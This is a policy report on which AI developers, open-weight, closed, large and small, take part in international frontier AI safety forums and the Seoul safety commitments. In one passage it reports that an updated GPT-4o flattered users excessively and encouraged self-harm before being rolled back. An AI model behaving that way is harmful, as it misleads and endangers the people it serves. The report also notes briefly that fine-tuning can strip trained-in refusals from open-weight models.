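# Which developers should take part in international frontier AI safety forums

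## Open-weight developers, smaller developers and safety forums

In international frontier AI safety forums, developers of the most capable AI models meet, sign pledges or report on how they handle the models' dangers. Governments and companies have set up several of these forums since 2023. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, though each forum sets its own threshold. Large laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which can pay for training at the frontier, have taken part in most of the forums. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download have taken part in some forums but not others, as have developers with far less money and computing power. These two groups overlap less than people tend to assume.

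The case for a wide forum is that caution at one company achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observed that any company remains free to do this with minimal evaluation, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best downloadable model only 93 days behind the frontier in early December 2026. The case for a narrow forum is that a handful of companies can agree quickly and trust one another with sensitive findings, and each added member makes both harder.

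### Weights, and what a developer can do after release

A language model converts its input into numbers, combines them with stored numbers called weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training, which adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions improve, is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that draws on over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy has the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Apple desktop computers.

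Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service that its developer or a partner controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, under a licence that leaves people free to use and change it. Journalists and companies often say "open source" when they mean open-weight, but the difference is large in practice. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source is the usual one. Some releases fall in between. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, a researcher who builds such models, gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron, for which the company publishes much but not all of the data.

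For a safety forum, the important distinction is between closed and open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum and places the critical boundary where weights become public, because the developer's operational control ends there. Releasing the data and code as well helps outsiders study or repeat the training but does not further reduce the developer's control.

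| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes, on its own service | No | No |
| Can it update safeguards? | Yes, for all users at once | Only in a new version, which users may ignore | Only in a new version, which users may ignore |
| Can it withdraw access? | Yes | No, existing copies keep working | No, existing copies keep working |
| What can outsiders do? | Send requests, and sometimes fine-tune through the service | Run, alter and pass on the model | Also study and repeat the training |

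On a closed service, every request passes through machines that the developer or its partner runs, so the developer can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts that look abusive. Even so, closed developers see rather little of what people finally do with a model, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. When users download the weights, their requests need never leave their own computers. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusals trained into the weights take more effort to remove, but fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can remove them, and can weaken them even when the user intends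 no harm.

Developers cannot update or withdraw an open-weight model the way they can a closed one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this if the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded over 3 million times a month. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which probably stops many casual misusers, but this does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

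A developer keeps some control over downloaded weights through the licence. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open limit commercial use, and Lambert lists other conditions now in use, including a security review that the Chinese company Z.AI requires for its GLM-5.3 model above a threshold of $10 billion. But courts have tested few of these terms, and a developer can enforce a licence only against someone it can identify and sue. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

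Once a model's weights are released, whoever runs a copy controls how that copy is used. Together AI, Groq and several other companies host Muse Spark Open, and each can monitor its own customers and cut them off, but Meta cannot do this for them. Others who hold the weights may not want to monitor users at all. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), they can combine the model with others, compress it for cheaper hardware, build it into an autonomous agent, and redistribute the result, all without the developer's knowledge.

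Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. The developer of a closed model can correct its release decision later, or open the model at any time, but an open-weight developer has to do nearly all of its safety work before release. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set more conservative warning levels, so that a lower measured capability triggers further safety measures. Staged release reduces the problem somewhat, since a developer can first offer the model as a service and see how people use it before publishing the weights. Closed developers keep their advantage only as long as nobody steals the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

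### Openness and size are separate properties

"Open-weight" describes how a model reaches its users, and "small" describes the means of the company behind it. All four combinations exist.

Meta and Amazon are both large companies that release model weights. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. In the comparison it issued with Ergo, Amazon (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as closed models, the familiar case of a large developer that keeps its weights private.

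Among small developers, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, releases much more than model weights. In November 2026 it released Olmicro, five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, along with the training code, the logs and copies of the models saved at successive stages of training. Synthesia, a London company that makes video avatars, shows that a small developer can also be closed. Its *Interactive Avatar API* lets other companies build products on its Express-3 model through a service. According to Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*, the company made a pre-tax loss of $69.9 million that year. Its revenue would not have paid for one leading general-purpose model. Synthesia's product is specialised, and no frontier forum would put the company high on a list of invitations.

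A developer's size also doesn't determine how strong its open-weight models are. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company with far fewer resources than Amazon or Meta, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Amazon measured 77.9% for Kimi, 74.2% for its own Ergo and 56.6% for Meta's Muse Spark Open. On a private Amazon test, Ergo scored 65.4, Kimi 58.6 and Muse Spark Open 28.1. The order of the top two depends on the test, and Amazon has some interest in the results of its own test. Moonshot's model scored far higher than Meta's on both.

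Developers are also hard to classify by openness because, unlike size, it is a property of individual models, not companies. OpenAI, for example, sells access to GPT-6 Astra but gives away the weights of gpt-oss. A forum that wanted to admit or exclude "open-weight developers" would first have to decide whether OpenAI is one.

Open weights and small size raise different concerns. Meta loses control of a model after releasing its weights as completely as Ai2 does, and the loss is more worrying in Meta's case because its model is more capable. The complaint that safety paperwork costs too much depends on a developer's size. Ai2 and Synthesia could both make it with some justification, but Amazon could not. An argument for exempting small developers therefore does not justify exempting open-weight ones, although people often conflate the two in debate.

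### Hearing, binding and informing

A forum can hear a developer's views and evidence, bind the developer to safety measures by law or by a public promise, or give it confidential information. A good reason to do one of these may be a poor reason to do another.

The case for hearing from a developer depends on what it knows. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, reviewed an existing safety framework stage by stage. They identified the measures that work only if the developer still controls the model, such as restricting access or rolling back a release, and proposed substitutes. A forum made up only of closed developers might well write a standard full of such measures without noticing that open-weight developers could not carry them out. Small developers also have evidence to offer. Ai2 reports that independent researchers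 have used its published models and data to find unintended behaviours and to trace where a model's reasoning comes from. Hearing from many developers also takes little effort, since a forum can accept written evidence from a hundred of them and still limit negotiations to ten.

The value of binding a developer to a promise depends on the harm it could otherwise do. Ai2's expertise is a strong reason to listen to it, but there is little point in binding it on account of Olmicro, a model of modest power with 2.7 billion weights. The potential for harm is a reason to bind Moonshot, whatever the company's size. An open-weight developer cannot promise to monitor misuse or recall a dangerous model, but it can promise to remove hazardous material from the training data, let outside auditors in before release, and test altered versions of the model as well as the original. OpenAI tested altered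 versions of gpt-oss by fine-tuning the models for harmful purposes itself, and reported that they stayed below the level it defines as high capability. Promises about conduct after release would have to come from the companies that host and distribute the weights, which a forum of developers alone does not include.

Confidential information might be a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, or a finding that some training method produces a dangerous skill. Whether to share it with a developer depends on whether the developer can act on it and keep it secret. An open-weight developer can act on a warning that arrives before release. After release, it can fix only the next version, and every copy of the old one stays exposed, so a leak would do more lasting damage than it would with a closed model. This looks like a reason to keep open-weight developers out of the most sensitive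 exchanges. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If so, closed developers have their own reason to want open-weight developers warned early, and to learn what those developers have found. A small company, with thirty people for example, may lack the staff and secure systems to protect confidential information, whether its models are open or closed.

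### Four ways of choosing participants

Participants have joined forums when a host invited them, when they met a threshold set in a rule, when they signed voluntarily, or when existing members admitted them.

The British government chose who would attend the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park by invitation. A host that does this can include anyone it thinks is important, even a developer that meets no formal test, and does not have to explain why it left another out.

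The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A threshold like this applies to every developer equally and does not depend on anyone's goodwill. Its weakness is that the amount of computation used in training can become a poorer guide to a model's capability. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that this small company spent about $4 million on computation to train a model that predicted unseen text better than every openly available base model it tested (a base model has not yet had the further training that makes an assistant). By the company's figures, the run took about five times the computation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, or between one and two times 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a fifth of the European threshold. A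 model that predicts text well is still some way short of a finished frontier system, but if such savings spread, a fixed threshold will miss developers that it would once have caught.

Companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* voluntarily, and the British government was still adding names in February 2025. A voluntary process is open to developers of any size or release policy, but the least careful companies have the least reason to join.

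Existing members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, decide which companies can join. Members may speak more freely about flaws in their own models when they have chosen each other. But they also compete with the companies that apply, and all four founders sell access to closed models.

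## The government summits and the UN dialogue

Britain hosted the first government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and in July 2026 the United Nations held a dialogue open to all 193 member states. Attendance grew greatly over this period, while company promises to test models for dangerous capabilities went from a central part of the programme to a minor one. The larger attendance may not have caused that change.

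### The guest list at Bletchley Park

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, 46 universities and civil-society groups, and 40 companies and industry bodies. The British technology news site UKTN found in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States. When grouped by their main business at the time, 23 of the 40 were developers that trained general-purpose or generative models.

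| Type | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratories and established companies that trained models | 15 | Alibaba, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Salesforce, Tencent, xAI |
| Smaller developers of models | 8 | Adept, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Imbue, Mistral, Stability AI |
| Chip and electronics makers | 5 | Arm, Graphcore, Nvidia, Samsung, Sony |
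| Other software, data and defence companies | 6 | Darktrace, Faculty AI, Helsing, Palantir, Rise Networks, Scale AI |
| Safety and security research companies | 3 | Apollo Research, Conjecture, Trail of Bits |
| Industry bodies and funders | 3 | Frontier Model Forum, Omidyar Group, techUK |

A few of these classifications are debatable. Nvidia and Samsung made chips but also trained models, and Google appears twice because the government listed its DeepMind laboratory separately.

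At least seven of the 23 had already published model weights. Meta, Alibaba and Databricks were large companies. The smaller ones were Mistral, a French company founded that spring; Stability AI, which made the Stable Diffusion image generator; EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; and Hugging Face, which had helped build BLOOM, a language model. The government listed an eighth such developer, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, under academia, although its Falcon model was among the largest anyone could download.

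Open-weight developers and smaller developers both had a fair number of places, though Ai2 is missing from the list. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* had told readers to expect top technology firms but no medium-sized or smaller ones, which was not true of AI developers.

### The second day and the testing agreement

Far fewer companies took part in the talks on testing. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the arrangement to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). On the second day, ministers from all 28 countries could attend one session, which commissioned the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Sunak chaired another session for what Clifford called "like-minded" countries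 and the companies operating in them.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in Sunak's session: ten countries, the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. (Clifford spoke of nine companies, presumably counting Google once.) Two of the eight open-weight developers, Meta and Mistral, took part, and Mistral was the only one of the smaller developers in the table to do so.

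Clifford wanted governments to test models because companies do not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and because companies face commercial pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and Clifford doubted that it could take that long again.

It is unclear how firmly the companies committed themselves. In the published statement, participants recognised the importance of working together on tests of the next generation of models, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place before and after release. The statement contains no promise by any company to hand over a model, sets no deadline, and gives governments no power to delay a release. The UK government went further in its summary as chair of the summit, saying that countries and companies had "agreed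 to state-led testing" before release. Clifford told MPs much the same, adding that the companies would work with national security bodies. He had helped to arrange the deal, so his account deserves some weight, but he also had an interest in presenting it as a success.

Clifford also said that testers need a model in whatever form the public will get it. If people will use it only through a chatbot, testing through a chatbot is the minimum. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers need the full model, and if users will be able to fine-tune it, testers must try that too. Meta and Mistral therefore faced a more demanding test than a closed developer would, and had more to gain from it, because neither could repair a model after publishing its weights.

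Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list but not in Sunak's session. Clifford told MPs that there had been no quarrel with China. He argued that the Chinese companies did not serve customers abroad and Western AI companies did not serve customers in China, so each side could test its own. This was a reasonable description of closed services, but it was already wrong about open-weight models. Alibaba had published its first Qwen models that August, and anyone in Europe or America could download them. Clifford also argued that intrusive security testing is easier among governments that already cooperate on security, and this reason holds up better.

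### Why the list was short, and who objected

The UK government's introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published before the event, limited attendance to around 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused. It also restricted the subject to frontier models and a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, leaving bias, misinformation and job losses mainly to other international bodies. People without a seat could contribute through four official events held beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute.

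According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Clifford said that many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but that only companies "building the most powerful models" would get in. He denied that the organisers meant to "pull up the drawbridge" behind the leading companies. They wanted proper scrutiny of companies whose systems might be dangerous. When an MP asked about BGI, a Chinese genomics group, ministers replied that they had considered national security in choosing guests, according to the website Parallel Parliament.

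These reasons explain the second-day session better than they explain the full list of attendees, which included Sony, Helsing and Rise Networks, companies that were not building the most powerful models. The government later put attendance at about 150. Outsiders also cannot check how it applied its rule. Byline Times (2023) complained in October that the public could not find out who was coming. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows that in November an MP asked for the lists of invitees and attendees, and the minister, Saqib Bhatti, pointed only to the published list of attendees. A developer missing from that list may have turned down an invitation or never received one.

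The most prominent objection from supporters of open models was the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised with Columbia University. Its 1,821 signatories accepted that people can abuse open models but argued that they can abuse proprietary ones too. They believed that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that rushing through the wrong regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. The signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Yann LeCun of Meta, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face.

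All four of their organisations were on the Bletchley list, and Mistral and Meta also sat in Sunak's session. They disagreed with the direction of policy, and attending the summit did not resolve that. One of the first-day roundtables, summarised in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), credited open models with transparency and with enabling research, but warned that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. The statement offers no solution to that problem, because more scrutiny helps people find a fault but doesn't recall the copies. Clifford named open-source release among the big questions the summit left unanswered, and scientists at another roundtable recommended discussing it "but not too heatedly".

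The complaint about exclusion came mainly from the more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners who sent Sunak an open letter on 30 October. Cantwell-Corn (2023) presented the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* on behalf of Connected by Data, one of its three coordinators. The signatories protested that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building frontier systems helped to shape the rules. They had a point about workers, since the attendance list includes no trade union. Their case was weaker on civil society in general, because two of the letter's backers, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, were represented at the summit, Mozilla through the Mozilla Foundation. The signatories were asking for more influence for people affected by AI, not for invitations to more developers.

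Some start-ups made that second request. In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), Victor Botev of the Norwegian company Iris.ai said that smaller firms and open-source developers often pioneer new ideas but go unheard on regulation. Emad Mostaque, whose small company Stability AI released open-weight models, had been invited to the summit and supported it.

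The organisers' main defence, which Clifford had already given, was that a summit about the most powerful models needed the companies making them. After the summit, Clifford told MPs that it was "completely legitimate" to think about harms well beyond catastrophe, and that the roundtables had covered bias and discrimination. Bhatti answered that the government had engaged widely before the summit to hear a range of views. But consultation beforehand falls well short of the "equal seat at the table" that the letter's signatories had asked for.

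### Paris, February 2025

Supporters of openness prepared for the Paris summit at the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024 for more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) presents the results. Staff of Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Ai2 were among the co-authors. No government summit had brought such a mix of large and small developers together to write a joint text about open models.

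The group started from the view that safety depends at least as much on the whole system around a model as on the model itself. A company that buys access to a closed model usually gets filters with it. A company that downloads an open-weight model often has to find and fit its own, from a young market in which many tools duplicate one another or do not work together. The convening therefore proposed five priorities for research:

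- ways for affected communities to take part in decisions about safety
- content filters that will keep up with new uses and new kinds of model
- shared safety infrastructure for the whole open ecosystem
- stronger safeguards for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves
- broader classifications of the harms AI can cause

It also identified a shortage of safety tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound. It found weak defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

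These proposals would help a hospital or a software company that wants to use an open-weight model responsibly. They would do much less about deliberate misuse, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters off. François and colleagues distinguish accidental harm from deliberate misuse, but most of their proposals concern tools for willing users. None of the five priorities is a rule about when a developer should withhold weights.

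François and colleagues report that their recommendations informed the French summit, and the outcome was closer to their idea of safety than to Bletchley's. France, with India as co-chair, called the event the AI Action Summit and drew participants from over 100 countries. The closing statement lists safety with openness, inclusion and transparency, and includes separate priorities on jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

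Companies made no new joint promise in Paris about testing frontier models, although those that had signed the Seoul pledge of May 2024 were due to publish safety frameworks by then. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox backed ROOST, a new non-profit that builds free, open-source tools for online safety. These tools are close to the shared infrastructure that participants in the convening had wanted, but funding them places no conditions on a company's own releases.

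### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was much larger again, with a public exhibition and hundreds of thousands of visitors. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. Secure and trustworthy AI was one of its seven themes, and most of the others concerned access, skills, science and economic growth.

In New Delhi, developers signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, to help governments study the effects on jobs, and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part, as did four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket AI. The companies varied in size, and also in openness, since Sarvam had published the weights of some of its models.

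The promise on languages has some safety value, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi. But neither promise covers testing for biological or cyber capabilities, government access before release, or what a developer should do with a model that turns out to be dangerous. Joining was easy for small companies largely because the promises required little of anyone.

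### The UN dialogue and the AI for Good commission

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Its four themes were the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights with human oversight. A 40-member scientific panel presented its first report and deliberately made no policy recommendations.

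Companies are one of several groups of interested parties that take part in the UN dialogue. Six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and the meeting included a session for participants from outside government. A developer does not need a frontier model to contribute, and taking part does not bind it to anything. Some specialists who discussed the dialogue later that month found the talks abstract, while others thought it was the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the direction of AI governance. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

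The AI for Good Global Commission is much smaller, with about 44 members, including heads of state, heads of UN agencies and company executives. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, launched it on 2 July 2026 with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. Companies take part through seats held by individuals. These members include Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Aidan Gomez of Cohere.

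Tanner and colleagues mention no capability threshold or open application for these seats. Amazon and Nvidia both publish model weights, so the commission includes open-weight developers, but these are two of the richest in the world. Cohere is the only smaller developer named above. The choice of members matters less for frontier safety than it might, because the commission has prioritized the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

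### Did the crowd weaken the promises?

Bletchley provides the best evidence for the claim, since the same host held a broad gathering and a narrow one there within two days. Clifford admitted that the declaration by all 28 countries had to stay "relatively high-level", and he linked this to China's participation. It was Sunak's smaller session that dealt with government testing. But the sessions differed mainly in which governments were present, and two open-weight developers took part in the narrow one without preventing an agreement. Clifford would not tell MPs who had argued for what, so it is possible that these developers softened the wording.

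The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is evidence against the claim that larger numbers alone weaken promises. More companies signed it than attended Sunak's session at Bletchley, and its terms were more specific.

A change in what the host governments wanted explains more. Soon after Bletchley, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that France and South Korea would be able to fit the agenda to their national AI goals, as Britain had done, and noted that open-source AI was a core element of France's strategy. CSIS published this before anyone could know who would attend the Paris summit, so the attendance cannot have influenced its prediction. The signatures on the Mozilla statement also support this explanation. Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, signed it in 2023, as did Anne Bouverot, whom President Macron later made his special envoy for the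 Paris summit.

Other governments were changing too. The United States had joined the testing session under President Biden, but by February 2025 Donald Trump was president. Vance would presumably have given much the same speech to an audience of 100. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its concerns, for reasons unrelated to any guest list.

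The UN consultation provides another check because it separated governments' responses from everyone else's. Only governments put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. This result shouldn't carry too much weight, because respondents chose to write in and "safety" can cover anything from chatbots for children to biological weapons. Still, it is the opposite of what one would expect if companies and campaigners had crowded safety out.

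The two explanations overlap, since a host that wants investment or wider access to AI has good reason to invite more people. A large attendance probably made the joint declarations vaguer, because dozens of governments had to accept every line. But a company pledge needs agreement only from the companies that sign it, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have promised to test for dangerous capabilities as well as for languages, despite the large attendance in New Delhi.

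## The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework. A framework explains which severe dangers a developer tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. Four more companies had joined by February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Of the eight that had not, five were smaller developers that release model weights, but size seems to explain the missing frameworks better than openness does.

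### How the 20 companies came to sign

All nine companies from Sunak's testing session at Bletchley Park signed the Seoul commitments. The other seven signatories were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. Of these seven, only Zhipu and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had not been at Bletchley.

Little is known about how the two governments approached companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes the 16 as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", but does not explain how they were selected or list any companies that declined. It is hard to see why that description would cover Samsung but not Alibaba, which had attended Bletchley and was already publishing strong models.

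Developers that released their models openly could clearly join. In the same announcement, Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, said the institute was "committed to open source its large language models", and Nick Clegg of Meta praised Llama 3, which Meta had released since Bletchley. The governments knew that some signatories would keep publishing weights.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government added Magic, Minimax, 01.AI and NVIDIA to the list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, asked the British technology ministry for comment and got no reply, so it is unclear whether the government recruited these companies or they asked to join. Minimax and 01.AI brought the number of Chinese signatories to three. The Chinese government had not signed the Seoul summit's declaration.

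DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known open-weight developers, never signed the commitments, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has independent experts grade AI companies twice a year. Moonshot AI, Tencent, Hugging Face, Stability AI, EleutherAI and Ai2 are also missing from the list of 20 signatories. The absence of Ai2 and EleutherAI matters little because their models are well below the frontier, but DeepSeek's absence matters more. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek in May 2024, but by the time the UK government added names to the list in February 2025, the company's app had sent NVIDIA's share price down sharply. By then, DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies had made similar pledges inside China.

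### Which promises survive the release of weights

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes in its history of British AI policy. At the time, all three companies kept their strongest models closed. Unsurprisingly, some of the commitments suit closed models better than open ones.

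The promises cover only frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, this definition excludes nearly every open-weight model, because the best of them usually trail the best closed ones by some months. A developer slightly behind the frontier could sign, publish a framework, and then argue that it did not yet cover any of the developer's models. The British government evidently expected more, since it announced that each company that had not already published a framework would do so.

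For a model that does fall within the definition, there are eight numbered commitments, and an introduction that lists current good practice.

**Testing before release.** Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to consider "foreseeable use and misuse". An open-weight developer can do all of this because it alone controls the model until release. It has more to test than a closed developer, since foreseeable misuse includes misuse of fine-tuned copies. The promise covers the model's whole life, and the developer can still test its own copy with newer tools after release.

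**Setting thresholds.** Companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose it, and monitor how close their models come to it. Open-weight developers can do this too, though they need the more conservative thresholds that Tse and colleagues recommend. Signatories may take safeguards into account, but an open-weight developer has to base its thresholds mostly on what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

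The commitments on reducing risk after release don't work for open-weight models. Companies promised to monitor whether their safeguards are adequate and to add more "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds", but a developer can do neither reliably once people have downloaded its model. It can still offer safety tools. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against a written policy. A company that runs a public chatbot may well install it, but people who download a model aren't required to.

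Companies promised that, in extreme cases, they would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. An open-weight developer can keep this promise until it releases a model, and can later cancel a successor. It cannot recall a published model, but the text does not explicitly require it to.

The duty to protect weights covers only "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so a developer that deliberately publishes its weights does not breach it. The drafters seem to have had open release in mind. The duty still matters to an open-weight developer that finds a model too dangerous to release, because a thief could publish the weights.

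**Sharing information.** Companies promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, to give trusted bodies such as their home governments the details they cannot make public, and to explain what part outsiders play in their assessments. Open-weight developers can do this at least as well as closed ones, and outsiders can check some of their claims by running the model. But open-weight developers lack information about how people use their models. It is also harder for them to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, one of the practices in the introduction, because anyone who runs the model can usually skip the watermarking step.

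In the remaining commitment, on internal accountability, companies agree to assign roles and resources to the work. Doing so takes staff, and the commitment is the same for open and closed models.

An open-weight developer can carry out almost all the commitments that apply before release, but it cannot ensure that risks stay below a threshold afterward. It can sign in good faith only if it leaves enough margin below the threshold at release to allow for better fine-tuning methods and new tools, and nobody knows how to measure that margin well.

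### Who published a framework

The most recent count of all 20 companies comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models and advised several companies on their first frameworks. In the table, "mixed" means a company has published the weights of some significant models and kept others closed.

| Company | Country | Release policy | Signed | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Mixed | May 2024 | Early 2025 |
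| Anthropic | United States | Closed | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| Cohere | Canada | Mixed | May 2024 | By March 2025 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Mixed | May 2024 | By March 2025 |
| Google | United States | Mixed | May 2024 | By May 2024 |
| IBM | United States | Mostly open | May 2024 | Summary of existing practices only |
| Inflection AI | United States | Closed | May 2024 | None |
| Magic | United States | Closed | February 2025 | By March 2025 |
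| Meta | United States | Mixed | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | United States | Mixed | May 2024 | By March 2025 |
| Minimax | China | Mostly open | February 2025 | None |
| Mistral AI | France | Mixed | May 2024 | None |
| Naver | South Korea | Mixed | May 2024 | 2024 |
| NVIDIA | United States | Mostly open | February 2025 | By March 2025 |
| OpenAI | United States | Mixed | May 2024 | 2023 |
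| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Closed | May 2024 | For on-device AI only |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Mostly open | May 2024 | None |
| xAI | United States | Mixed | May 2024 | Draft by March 2025, final by December 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | Mostly open | May 2024 | None |
| 01.AI | China | Mostly open | February 2025 | None |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published frameworks in December 2025. Six companies had published nothing, and two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower. METR had listed the same 12 and the same six in March 2025. The Paris deadline apparently prompted companies that were already willing, and no others published in the following nine months. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June, covers only seven of the signatories but found that Mistral and Zhipu still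 had no framework.

Size divides the companies fairly cleanly. Twelve of them are large laboratories or big established companies, counting G42, and ten of those published a framework. IBM and Samsung are the other two. Among the eight smaller developers, only Cohere and Magic published one. (Inflection belongs with the smaller developers here, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit.)

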